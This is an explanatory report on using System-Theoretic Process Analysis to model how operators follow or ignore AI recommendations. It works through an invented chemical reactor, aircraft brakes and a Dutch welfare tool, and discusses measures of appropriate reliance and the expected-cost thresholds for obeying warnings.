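# Unsafe control actions when an operator acts on an AI recommendation: overtrust, undertrust and their losses

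## How hazard analysis describes a person who acts on advice

In hazard analysis, a branch of safety engineering, analysts work out how a system could cause harm before it does. This report covers systems in which an AI model gives advice and a human operator with the authority to act decides how to respond. The operator can cause harm by following a wrong recommendation, by ignoring a right one, or by acting on a right one too late. These cases are hard to find with methods that search for broken parts, because no part of the machinery has to break.

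System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead searches for inadequate control. It is based on an account of accidents by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the usual guide is the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). In March 2025, SAE International published an industry standard for the method, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). Vernacchia (2025) reports in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* that practitioners from more than 47 companies worked on the standard over five years and kept the method's four main steps.

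### Accidents in which nothing broke

Most older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. In fault tree analysis, for instance, the analyst starts from the accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. The remedy is to make the parts more reliable or put barriers between one failure and the next.

*A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) retells a case from a batch reactor in England that does not fit this picture. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into the condenser that carried the heat away. If a fault appeared anywhere in the plant, the specification required the computer to sound an alarm and hold both flows where they were. One day the computer received a signal of low oil in a gearbox, so it sounded the alarm and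 held the flows. But catalyst had just gone in and the cooling water had only begun to increase, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had worked to its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands happened during a restart. A protection system closed the gas discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, but this trapped gas whose pressure was rising. Meanwhile, the operators increased the heat on a reactor that was already too hot. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes what they knew at the time. They had no reading of how fast the temperature was climbing and thought the reactor was starting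 up too slowly. They took the alarms for a normal part of startup and, like the plant's designers, believed that the liquid they were heating could not react with the catalyst. Calling this "operator error" is fair but not very useful, because adding heat was sensible given those beliefs.

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Controls must keep the system's behaviour within limits, such as pressure below a given value, and an accident happens when they fail to do so. Component failures still count as causes, but so do design flaws, missing information and mistaken beliefs. She also expects AI in process control to worsen the difficulties of operators who already spend their time supervising automation, though she offers no data for this.

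The size of STPA's advantage over other methods is less settled than the handbook suggests. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older techniques found, and more. Eight years later Leveson is more guarded and counts very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the process industry's standard method, in which a team asks what would follow from each deviation from intended conditions. The comparison she rates highest concerned a gas-cleaning system at a fertiliser plant. An expert HAZOP team generated 436 actions but missed a valve function that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, working for less than half the time and also unaware of the fire, anticipated its causes. This comparison covers only one plant, and the summary comes from STPA's originator. It is still relevant to advice because the HAZOP had not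 adequately considered, among other things, operators' wrong assumptions about the automation.

### The control loop

STPA uses a few basic terms, which Moerdijk illustrates. A controller is a person or system that makes decisions to achieve a goal, here the operators. The controlled process is what the controller acts on, here the reactor. A control action is a command to that process, such as more heat. Feedback is the information the controller gets back, such as temperatures, pressures and alarms. The process model comes between feedback and action, and is what the controller believes about the state and behaviour of the process. In software it may be a handful of variables. In a person, engineers usually call it a mental model.

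Controllers choose commands based on their process model, so even a competent controller can give harmful commands when that model is false. The model can be wrong because feedback is false, late or absent, or because the controller misreads accurate feedback.

Leveson and Thomas warn that a line of control on the diagram does not imply obedience, which matters a good deal for advice. The line shows only that an instruction can be given. Air traffic controllers instruct pilots, for example, but pilots may refuse when safety requires it.

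### The four steps, on an invented reactor

This report uses an invented chemical plant as its example throughout. The plant has a reactor that can overheat, and an operator can stop the feed of raw material. An AI model monitors the sensors and either recommends stopping the feed or stays silent. Because its job is to warn, its silence amounts to a recommendation to keep the feed running.

The first step is to name the losses and the hazards. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders will not accept. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. The distinction is based on what designers can influence. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot choose the wind that carries a release towards a town, but they can work to prevent the release.

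- L-1: injury to people.
- L-2: damage to the plant.
- H-1: the reactor's temperature goes beyond its limit, which can lead to L-1 and L-2.
- H-2: the plant shuts down abruptly without need, which can also lead to L-1 and L-2.

Neither hazard mentions the operator or the AI model. Leveson and Thomas insist on keeping possible causes, such as "operator is distracted", out of the list of hazards, because an analyst who includes some causes at the start will tend to overlook others.

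A needless shutdown (H-2) can do harm beyond lost production, even though stopping is normally the safe choice. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, lists shutdown as a hazard for a nuclear plant but ties it only to lost generation. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can be physically dangerous. AIChE (2024), the American chemical engineers' institute, cautions that an emergency shutdown may leave equipment and valves in a different condition from a normal one. Restarting the plant adds further risk. Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new ‘Safety Digest’* reports two figures from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB): process safety incidents are five times more likely during startup than in normal operation, and half of them happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The CSB's *Safety Digest* includes a runaway reaction that killed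 two people at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia in 2008. The CSB figures combine planned and emergency stops, so they do not isolate the danger of an abrupt one.

Negating each hazard gives a safety constraint. The temperature must stay within its limit, and the plant must not shut down abruptly without need. The two constraints conflict, because an operator who stopped the feed at every small change in a gauge would satisfy the first but repeatedly violate the second, and one who never stopped it would do the reverse. If the analysis listed only H-1, blindly obeying every alarm would look like a safe policy.

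In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. The diagram shows functions rather than wiring, so it can include people and organisations. For the reactor, the operator is above the plant, sending down the command "stop feed" and receiving sensor readings. The AI model's place on the diagram is less obvious.

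In the third step, the analyst takes each control action in turn and asks when it would be unsafe. In the fourth, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a sound command might not take effect (because of a stuck valve, for instance). Leveson and Thomas sort the reasons for an unsafe action into failures of the controller itself, poor decision rules, unsafe instructions from another controller, and faulty process models. The analyst uses the scenarios to develop new requirements, design changes, procedures and tests, and can trace each one back to a loss on the original list.

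### What makes a control action unsafe

Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action as one that, "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard", and they distinguish four types. Their worked example is an aircraft's wheel brakes. A computer can apply the brakes automatically on landing and also pulses them to prevent skids. The crew can switch the computer off.

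| Type | Example from the aircraft's brakes |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide the action | The crew leaves the computer on while the brakes behave abnormally |
| The controller provides the action | The crew switches the computer off while the brakes work normally and the aircraft needs anti-skid |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | The crew switches the computer off before automatic braking has finished |
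| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The automatic brake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

The fourth type applies only to actions that have a duration. Switching something off has no duration, so the last example uses the automatic brake as its controller. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. The claim seems plausible, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. A command with too much or too little force, or in the wrong direction, belongs to the second type.

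A well-formed statement of an unsafe control action has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and the link to a hazard. In "the automatic brake provides the brake command during a normal take-off", the brake is the source, "provides" is the type, the brake command is the control action and the normal take-off is the context. The statement links to a hazard on the aircraft's list, which is slowing down when the aircraft is already too fast for the crew to abandon the take-off safely. The context mainly determines whether a command is unsafe, since braking is harmless on landing and a command that was unsafe in every context would not be included in the design.

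The context must also describe the actual state of the system, not what the controller believes. "The automatic brake provides the brake command during a normal take-off" is correct. "The automatic brake provides the brake command when it wrongly registers a landing" is incorrect because it includes a cause. Likewise, an operator who keeps feeding an overheating reactor has committed the same unsafe control action whether they were misled by an AI model that gave no warning or never looked at the screen. The difference between the two cases belongs in the fourth step, among the scenarios.

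An unsafe control action often does no harm, because it is defined by what it would lead to in a worst-case environment. If the brakes come on early in the take-off run, an alert crew may switch the computer off and lose only a few seconds. If they come on just past the decision speed, with a strong tailwind, the aircraft may leave the runway. Leveson and Thomas do not argue about which is likelier, because the designers would want to prevent the command in either case and the list is meant to record what they should prevent.

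Leveson and Thomas reason in the same way about safeguards. Their list includes failure of the automatic brake on landing, even though the aircraft has a separate manual braking system that might prevent the hazard. The manual system may not work or may not suit the situation, and nobody would deliberately build an automatic brake that fails on landing just because a manual one exists. The analysis also ideally begins before anyone has chosen the safeguards, so it is a poor idea to assume them.

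The rule against dismissing an error because a safeguard should catch it matters more for advice than for brakes. When a person acts on an AI model's recommendations, each tends to serve as the other's safeguard. The operator is there to catch bad recommendations, and the model is there to catch what the operator misses. An analyst who dismissed each one's errors because the other should catch them would have no errors left to examine.

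Worst-case reasoning also has a drawback, because the list of unsafe control actions does not show how often each one occurs. Leveson measures risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, not by the probability of failure, and Vernacchia's outline of the SAE standard places risk estimation in an appendix. An analyst can use STPA to establish that following a false alarm and ignoring a true one are both unsafe, but needs experiments and accident records to find out how often operators do either.

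### Trust and reliance

Much of that experimental work concerns trust, which in ordinary speech can mean either an attitude or a behaviour. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* uses "trust" for the attitude and "reliance" for the behaviour. It defines trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. At the reactor, trust is how the operator regards the AI model, and reliance is whether the operator stops the feed when the model recommends it.

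Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to use it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, then followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

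*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated trust and their tendency to follow the AI system's recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. Even that figure may overstate the link, because the correlation was negative within each of the three groups for which the study gives separate figures, though in one of them it was too weak to distinguish from chance. A relationship that changes sign when the sample is split is hard to interpret, except as a sign that a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

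STPA covers reliance in its third step, because stopping the feed or letting it run is a control action. It covers trust in the fourth step, because trust grows out of the operator's process model, which includes beliefs about the AI model as well as the reactor. A plant could therefore still have unsafe control actions, through haste or overload, even if its operators trusted the AI model exactly as much as they should.

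Research on older automation adds two terms. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, covers experiments with a simulated monitoring aid that involved no machine learning. It describes a commission error as following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automation did not detect it. Both errors involve relying too heavily on the aid, and neither term covers an operator who hears a correct alarm and does nothing.

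## Where the recommendation sits and who commits the unsafe action

At the invented reactor, the operator controls the feed and the AI model advises. Leveson and Thomas let an analyst draw that advice in the control structure as a control action, as feedback, or as other information, which can run sideways between controllers. The choice affects the third step of the analysis, which examines only control actions. The AI model can commit an unsafe control action only if its recommendation is drawn as a control action; otherwise, only the operator can.

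### Feedback, information or command

Leveson and Thomas give several tests for telling control from influence. A controller makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal. It typically also monitors those below it, has better means of judging how they are doing, and intervenes when the goal is at risk. Control is also closely tied to authority, so the ability to trigger a response is not enough. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to turn on a fan, but the reading does not control the fan. Similarly, a pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic controllers to respond, but pilots cannot give them orders and do not manage the airspace.

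The recommendation to stop the feed is not a control action, however reliably operators respond to it. It fails the test of authority because the operator is free to refuse it. It arguably passes the test of purpose, since engineers routinely treat an automatic brake as a controller with a goal, and an AI model built to keep a reactor within its limit could reasonably be treated the same way. It does less well on supervision. The model may have better information than the operator, but it monitors the reactor, not the operator, and it cannot intervene if the operator does nothing.

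The operator alone can commit an unsafe control action with the reactor's feed, whether the model's output is classed as feedback or as other information. The output is feedback if the model only turns the reactor's temperatures and pressures into a warning, as an elaborate sensor would. If the model also draws on records from other plants, "other information" is more accurate.

The wording of the recommendation probably matters more than the arrow. "The temperature will pass its limit in ten minutes" changes the operator's process model of the reactor, and the operator can check it against the gauges. "Stop the feed" can bypass the process model, because an operator can obey it without forming any belief about the reactor.

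Some analysts instead model advice as a control action. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in their *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, list rule-based software that alerts clinicians as a controller, with "generate an alert" as its control action.

According to Leveson and Thomas, mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. If an analyst wrongly labels a control action as feedback, the third step will not cover what happens when the signal is missing or late. But the fourth step covers this for all feedback, so the same scenario turns up there. Leveson and Thomas base this claim on how the method works and give no figures on how often it holds in practice.

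### An operator who must obey

The argument is harder to apply to an operator who has authority only on paper. Suppose the plant's managers require operators to stop the feed within thirty seconds of any recommendation to do so, and discipline those who don't. The model then recommends stopping the feed while the reactor is running normally. The operator sees from the gauges that the model is wrong but stops the feed anyway, causing the needless abrupt shutdown that the analysis lists as H-2.

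An analyst who has labelled the recommendation as information will record that the operator stopped the feed while the temperature was normal, and will look for a reason. The cause is in the operator's decision rule, "do whatever the model recommends". Leveson and Thomas include flawed decision rules among the causes to consider, so a careful analyst would find it. But the operator's process model is an obvious place to look, and a hurried analyst might prescribe clearer displays and more training for an operator who had read the display correctly and had no false belief.

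If the analyst has labelled the recommendation as a control action, the model's mistake appears in the third step as an unsafe action in its own right. The analyst can then explain the operator's action as a response to an unsafe instruction from another controller. The label also prompts the analyst to ask how the model detects whether the operator complied. Leveson and Thomas point out that a common flaw is for a controller to assume its earlier commands took effect. An AI model with this flaw might recommend once that the operator stop the feed, then issue nothing more, as though the feed had stopped. An operator who was still deciding could take that silence as an all-clear.

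Both analysts can find the causes, so the claim about labels largely holds. It is weaker for remedies, because analysts turn each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller that committed it. If the recommendation is labelled as information, the constraint is that the operator must not stop the feed while the temperature is normal. Operators under the thirty-second rule cannot obey that constraint without disobeying their managers. If the recommendation is labelled as a control action, there is also a constraint that the model must not recommend stopping the feed while the temperature is normal.

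A third drawing, with the managers as controllers, probably fits this plant best. Leveson and Thomas count it as control when managers assign priorities or airlines issue standard procedures, so the thirty-second rule is itself a control action. The model's output triggers the response, but the authority for that response lies with the people who wrote the rule. The rule is unsafe whenever the model is wrong.

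An AI recommendation is still advice if operators follow it 99 times out of 100, whether because the model is good or because they have stopped checking, as long as they have the authority to refuse the next one. What happens to an operator who refuses is a better guide to whether the recommendation is advice or a command than how often operators agree with it.

### The reactor's unsafe control actions

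In the rest of the example, operators may again refuse a recommendation without penalty, as is usual, so every unsafe control action on the feed is the operator's. In the table, "overheating" means the temperature is on course to pass its limit.

| | Unsafe control action | Type | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The operator does not stop the feed while the reactor is overheating and the model is silent | Not provided | H-1 |
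| UCA-2 | The operator does not stop the feed while the reactor is overheating and the model recommends stopping | Not provided | H-1 |
| UCA-3 | The operator stops the feed while the temperature is normal and the model recommends stopping | Provided | H-2 |
| UCA-4 | The operator stops the feed more than a set time after the model correctly recommends it | Too late | H-1 |
| UCA-5 | The operator resumes the feed before the reactor has cooled, after the model withdraws its recommendation | Too early | H-1 |

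In UCA-1, UCA-3 and UCA-5, the operator follows the model and the model is wrong. UCA-5 counts as following the model because the model's renewed silence amounts to a recommendation to run the feed. In UCA-2, the model is right and the operator does not act on its recommendation. In UCA-4, the operator acts on a correct recommendation, but too late for it to help.

The likely reasons for a late stop belong in the fourth step. The operator may have checked the gauges first, or waited to see whether the warning would clear. Whether there is time to check depends on the set time, which has to come from the physics of the reactor. Leveson and Thomas leave such values as placeholders until engineers can supply them. A two-minute check still leaves time to act if the operator has ten minutes, but it produces UCA-4 if the operator has ninety seconds.

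UCA-5 requires a second command, "resume feed". An analyst could instead treat the stoppage as one continuous action and record that the operator ended it too soon. Leveson and Thomas compare the same two options for an aircraft's brakes, one continuous command or separate commands to start and stop, and find that both cover the same problems.

The table leaves out the case where the operator stops the feed while the temperature is normal and the model is silent. The reactor is either overheating or normal, the model either recommends stopping or is silent, and the operator either stops the feed or does not, which makes eight combinations. Four of them are unsafe, and UCA-1, UCA-2 and UCA-3 cover the other three. In the missing case, the operator overrides a correct recommendation and causes a needless abrupt shutdown, which is easy to miss because it looks like caution.

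### One unsafe action or two

UCA-1 and UCA-2 differ only in what the model does, and an analyst could reasonably combine them. The rule that the context must describe the actual state of the system also permits keeping them separate, because a missing warning is a fact about the system rather than the operator's belief, and Leveson and Thomas allow a context to mention the states of controllers and their previous actions. But the context is also supposed to make the action unsafe, and feeding an overheating reactor is unsafe whatever the model recommends. On that reading there is one unsafe control action, "the operator does not stop the feed while the reactor is overheating", and a missing or ignored warning is a possible cause.

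A single entry is shorter and leaves room for causes unrelated to trust. Suppose the model recommends stopping but a display fault hides the recommendation. With two entries, this case goes under UCA-2, alongside cases where the operator saw the recommendation and dismissed it. Anyone who read UCA-2 as a record of undertrust would wrongly conclude that this operator had distrusted the model.

Listing UCA-1 and UCA-2 separately helps because they lead to different constraints. The constraint from UCA-2 is that the operator must respond to correct warnings. Under the one from UCA-1, the operator must notice overheating without any warning, which means watching the reactor independently. That is much more demanding, and the plant probably hoped the model would reduce this work. A team with a single entry could find one cause, propose one remedy and overlook the other duty.

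An analyst can also treat the model and the operator as a pair. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) extend STPA to teams of controllers by listing unsafe combinations of their actions. For two controllers with two possible actions each, they count sixteen combinations of acting and not acting, and eight more for the order in which actions start and end. The number of combinations grows quickly with team size, so they developed an algorithm to manage the list.

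The reactor needs only four combinations, because the model can only recommend a stop and the operator can only stop the feed. While the reactor is overheating, it is unsafe if neither acts (UCA-1) or if only the model acts (UCA-2). While the temperature is normal, it is unsafe if both act (UCA-3) or if only the operator acts (the case missing from the table). Considering the order of events adds UCA-4. Listing the combinations separately keeps one party's error from masking the other's.

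The technique does not quite fit an adviser. In the combinations that Kopeikin and colleagues set out, the controllers act on a shared process, and their relationships include sharing and transferring authority. The reactor's model has no authority over the feed, so the analyst would have to count its recommendation as a control action after all. The fit would improve if the model could stop the feed itself when the operator did not respond. Such arrangements may become more common. Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found that those in systems not yet in service were more complex than those already in use, although they caution that the sample does not represent all systems.

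Where the main concern at a plant is how people use advice, two entries seem worth the extra line. Each one records what the model did, so the analyst still has to find the operator's reasons.

### A welfare tool in the Netherlands

The wording of an unsafe control action causes similar trouble in an analysis of a real system. Avola is software that advises caseworkers in a Dutch city on whether applicants qualify for welfare benefits. It is a rule engine, so it applies rules that people have written in advance from welfare law and does not learn from data. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to examine how the tool and the organisations around it could wrongly deny someone benefits.

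Their main interest was the city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses, and how much an outsider could learn from it. They worked in five stages:

1. They interviewed four municipal staff.
2. They drafted a map of the control structure from the register, internal documents and the interviews.
3. They held a workshop on the register with two people from the municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates between citizens and the city, and two from civil society organisations.
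4. They asked these four and two of the municipal staff to correct and extend the map, in three-hour workshops with a worksheet of eleven questions.
5. They merged the six resulting maps and carried out the rest of the STPA themselves.

None of the eight participants was a caseworker, a benefits applicant or one of Avola's developers. The study's claims about caseworkers' behaviour are therefore hypotheses, based on earlier research and on what the participants suspected. The study is better evidence of how analysts build such a scenario than of how often the scenario occurs.

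According to the register, Avola decides nothing and the caseworker has the final say. Avola relies on government records about the applicant, which someone from the ombudsman's office pointed out may be out of date. In the scenario, the records are out of date and Avola wrongly recommends refusing benefits. The caseworker thinks the tool simply applies the law and does not notice the error, so an eligible person is left without benefits.

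A participant from a civil society organisation doubted that caseworkers' final say meant much in practice. Caseworkers may be short of time, and those who disagree with Avola may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check. If so, their position is a milder version of the operator's under the thirty-second rule. They are free to refuse, but only refusing brings extra work and scrutiny. The managers who set up the checks would then have some control over the outcome, which an analysis of the caseworker alone would miss.

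de Troya and colleagues describe the caseworker's unsafe action in two ways. When they explain their method, they give the example of a person who has the power to overturn a wrong recommendation and fails to do so, and they class this as an action not provided. In their table of results, the entry is "Caseworker approves erroneous Avola recommendation", which describes an action provided. Both could refer to the same caseworker making the same decision on the same file.

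"Fails to overturn" suggests that the recommendation will take effect unless somebody stops it, so the analyst looks for whatever makes overturning difficult. The analyst asks whether the caseworker can see which records Avola used and how old they are, how long it takes to overturn a recommendation, and what happens to caseworkers who do it often. These questions lead the analyst almost immediately to the written justification and the quality checks.

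The word "approves" suggests that nothing happens until the caseworker acts, so the analyst would focus on the moment of approval. The analyst would ask what was on the screen, what the caseworker believed about the applicant, and whether the software accepts an approval from someone who has not opened the file. One natural remedy would be to block approval until the caseworker confirms the date of the records.

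"Approves" is accurate if an application waits until the caseworker acts, and "fails to overturn" is accurate if the recommendation goes through by default. The register's description supports "approves", though the worry about justifications explains why "fails to overturn" might still describe part of the work. An analyst can postpone the choice by naming the decision itself, as in "the caseworker denies benefits while the applicant is eligible". This wording puts the true state of affairs in the context, as Leveson and Thomas require, and leaves both sets of questions for the fourth step.

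Under either wording, this is a commission error in Skitka's sense, because Avola made a recommendation and the caseworker followed it without adequate checking. This is true even if the analyst classes it as an action not provided, since an omission error would require Avola to have made no recommendation.

The table of results, which is only an excerpt from the full analysis, has two other weaknesses. It lists automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own weighing of the evidence, as a hazard that leads to the unsafe action, but automation bias is a cause and belongs in the fourth step. The entry also omits the caseworker who spots the mistake but lets it stand to avoid writing a justification, because that is not automation bias.

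The excerpt also has no entry for the opposite error, in which Avola correctly finds an applicant eligible but a caseworker overturns the recommendation and refuses the benefits. The applicant would suffer the same loss.

In the study, people other than caseworkers can also commit unsafe actions. Complaints about a decision go to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody pools them, a recurring fault in the rules will look like a series of unrelated grievances, so nobody will request a change and the developer will not correct the fault. De Troya and colleagues list both failures as unsafe control actions. They also found that the city did not track Avola's error rate. Asked in an official impact assessment how it measured errors, the city answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without an error rate, neither the caseworkers nor their managers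 can tell how far to trust the tool.

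## How much trust is too much or too little

To say that an operator trusts a model too much, an analyst needs some idea of the right amount. The usual answer comes from research on older automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too heavily, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See linked these behaviours to trust, saying that overtrust may lead to misuse and that distrust, their term for undertrust, may lead to disuse. Calibrated trust, which lies between overtrust and distrust, matches what the automation can do.

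### Trust that matches reliability

Trust can be right on average and still wrong in most situations. Suppose the reactor's model catches nearly every case of overheating during steady running but few during startup. An operator who always trusts it moderately trusts it too little for most of the year and too much when the plant restarts.

Lee and See define resolution as how closely a person's trust follows differences in a system's capability. Trust has functional specificity if it distinguishes between the system's parts and modes, and temporal specificity if it changes as the situation does. The operator whose trust stays at the same moderate level all year lacks all three, so calibration has to be judged against the system's reliability in the situation at hand.

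A person's general willingness to trust machines is a poor guide to how well their trust matches a particular machine's reliability. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that compared people with high and low scores on a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

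### Measuring what people do with advice

More recent studies of AI advice often measure reliance instead of trust, and assess whether that reliance is appropriate. Under the most common definition, people rely appropriately when they follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

An acceptance rate doesn't measure whether operators accept the right recommendations. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of a person who makes ten yes-or-no decisions with a model that is right about seven of them. The person accepts seven recommendations and overrides three. All ten final decisions are right if the overrides fall on the model's three mistakes, but only four are right if they fall on three of its correct recommendations. A 70% acceptance rate can therefore mean anything from 40% to 100% accuracy. Someone who could not tell good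 advice from bad would average 58%.

The switch fraction has a similar gap because it counts switches to both right and wrong answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer.

To find out whether people switch in the right cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask for a judgement before the advice and another after it. They then calculate two ratios:

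- **Relative AI reliance** = cases where the first judgement was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to it ÷ all cases where the first judgement was wrong and the advice was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** = cases where the first judgement was right, the advice was wrong and the person kept to their judgement ÷ all cases where the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong.

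Low relative AI reliance indicates that people ignore good advice, and low relative self-reliance indicates that they give in to bad advice. A person who always ended up with the better answer, whether their own first judgement or the AI's advice, would score 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the first judgement and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on themselves.

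Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 200 people who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The model was right about 86% of the time overall, but the researchers chose the sixteen reviews so that half came with wrong advice. Participants who saw the advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 29.59% and a relative self-reliance of 71.87%. The researchers take the higher figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That seems generous, because participants switched to wrong advice 28.13% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They apparently tended to keep their first answer whatever the model recommended. Their accuracy was 55.50% before the advice and 53.94% after it.

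A score that combines accepting right advice with overriding wrong advice can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An operator given those explanations would be no better protected against a wrong recommendation.

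The two ratios are useful in a laboratory but less so for the reactor. Operators seldom record a judgement before they see the model's advice, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people who record one may become anchored to it. The ratios also miss an important accident, UCA-1, in which the operator believes the reactor is fine, the model gives no warning and the reactor overheats. Because the operator's first judgement agrees with the advice, the case counts towards neither ratio. There is also little evidence about experts, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants.

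### Judging by the outcome or by the evidence

A more basic problem is that the common definition of appropriate reliance judges people by outcomes. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and illustrate it with two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail. The model gives the same advice on both, and the lender follows it both times. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by this definition the lender relied appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, even though no one could have told the two applications apart.

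Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which people should follow the model when they can expect it to outperform them. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model is right 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the model when unsure, and a rare mistake by the model doesn't make that the wrong choice.

A person may base the expectation on the model's record alone, or also on what they know about the case at hand, as when a photographer overrides automatic exposure because it is often wrong in snow. They may also consider the recommendation itself. Someone who knows that a model rarely gives false positives can accept its positive answers and check only the negative ones.

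Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging by outcomes can also produce contradictory diagnoses. In many experiments, people with a model's advice do worse than the model alone, which suggests they follow it too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests they follow it too much.

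Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the model from how well they choose when to follow it. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of adopting the model's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgement. The right level is that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. People incur reliance loss by following the model too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss by following it in the wrong cases. They can incur discrimination loss even at the right reliance level. The distinction roughly parallels Lee and See's between calibration and resolution. Telling people to trust the model less will not help those who already follow it as often as they should, but in the wrong cases.

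### When a warning is worth obeying

Following whichever party is more likely to be right works only if all mistakes are about equally harmful. At the reactor, ignoring a correct warning does more harm than obeying a false one, so a warning can be worth obeying even when it is probably wrong.

Let *p* be the probability that the reactor is overheating, given everything the operator knows. Let *N* be the cost of a needless stop and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning a failure to stop when the reactor is overheating, each measured against the cost of the right decision. Stopping the feed has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *N*, because the stop is needless only if the temperature is normal. Letting it run has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Stopping is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, or, rearranged, when

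*p* / (1 − *p*) > *N* / *M*

The left side is the odds that the operator needs to act. The operator should stop the feed when those odds exceed the loss from a needless stop divided by the loss from a miss. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) give a more general version of this rule for people who check AI-written text, and present it as a formal account of calibrated trust. In their terms, a person over-relies on the AI by setting a standard that is too lenient for the stakes.

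Suppose that the reactor overheats in 1 of every 1,000 episodes of operation. The model detects 95% of these cases and gives a false alarm in 2% of normal episodes. A miss costs 100 times as much as a needless stop. All these numbers are invented. Over 100,000 episodes, they give:

| | Model warns | Model is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor overheating | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Temperature normal | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
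| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 warnings, about 4.5%, are right. The operator should still act on them, because the odds that a warning is right are about 1 to 21, well above the threshold of 1 to 100 (a probability of about 1%). If a needless stop counts as one unit of loss, an operator who always follows the model loses 1,998 units to needless stops and 500 to the five misses. The total of 2,498 is about a quarter of the 10,000 lost by an operator who never stops the feed.

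The result does not depend much on the invented ratio of losses. An operator with no other evidence should stop the reactor when the model gives a warning and keep it running otherwise, as long as the loss from a miss is between about 21 and 19,600 times the loss from a needless stop. The base rate, which is how often the reactor overheats, can matter more. If overheating were five times as common during startup, about 19% of warnings during startup would be correct, even with the same model. If overheating occurred in fewer than about 1 in 4,750 episodes, a warning alone would no longer justify a stop.

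People often neglect base rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a breast-screening test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Because only 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet even physicians may put the figure at 80%, the test's detection rate. An operator who made the same mistake would expect 95% of warnings to be right, and might conclude after twenty false alarms that the model was broken. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say they often occur because designers ignored the base rate when they set the alarm's threshold. But frequent false alarms do not by themselves show that the threshold is wrong, and at this reactor disuse would be the worse mistake.

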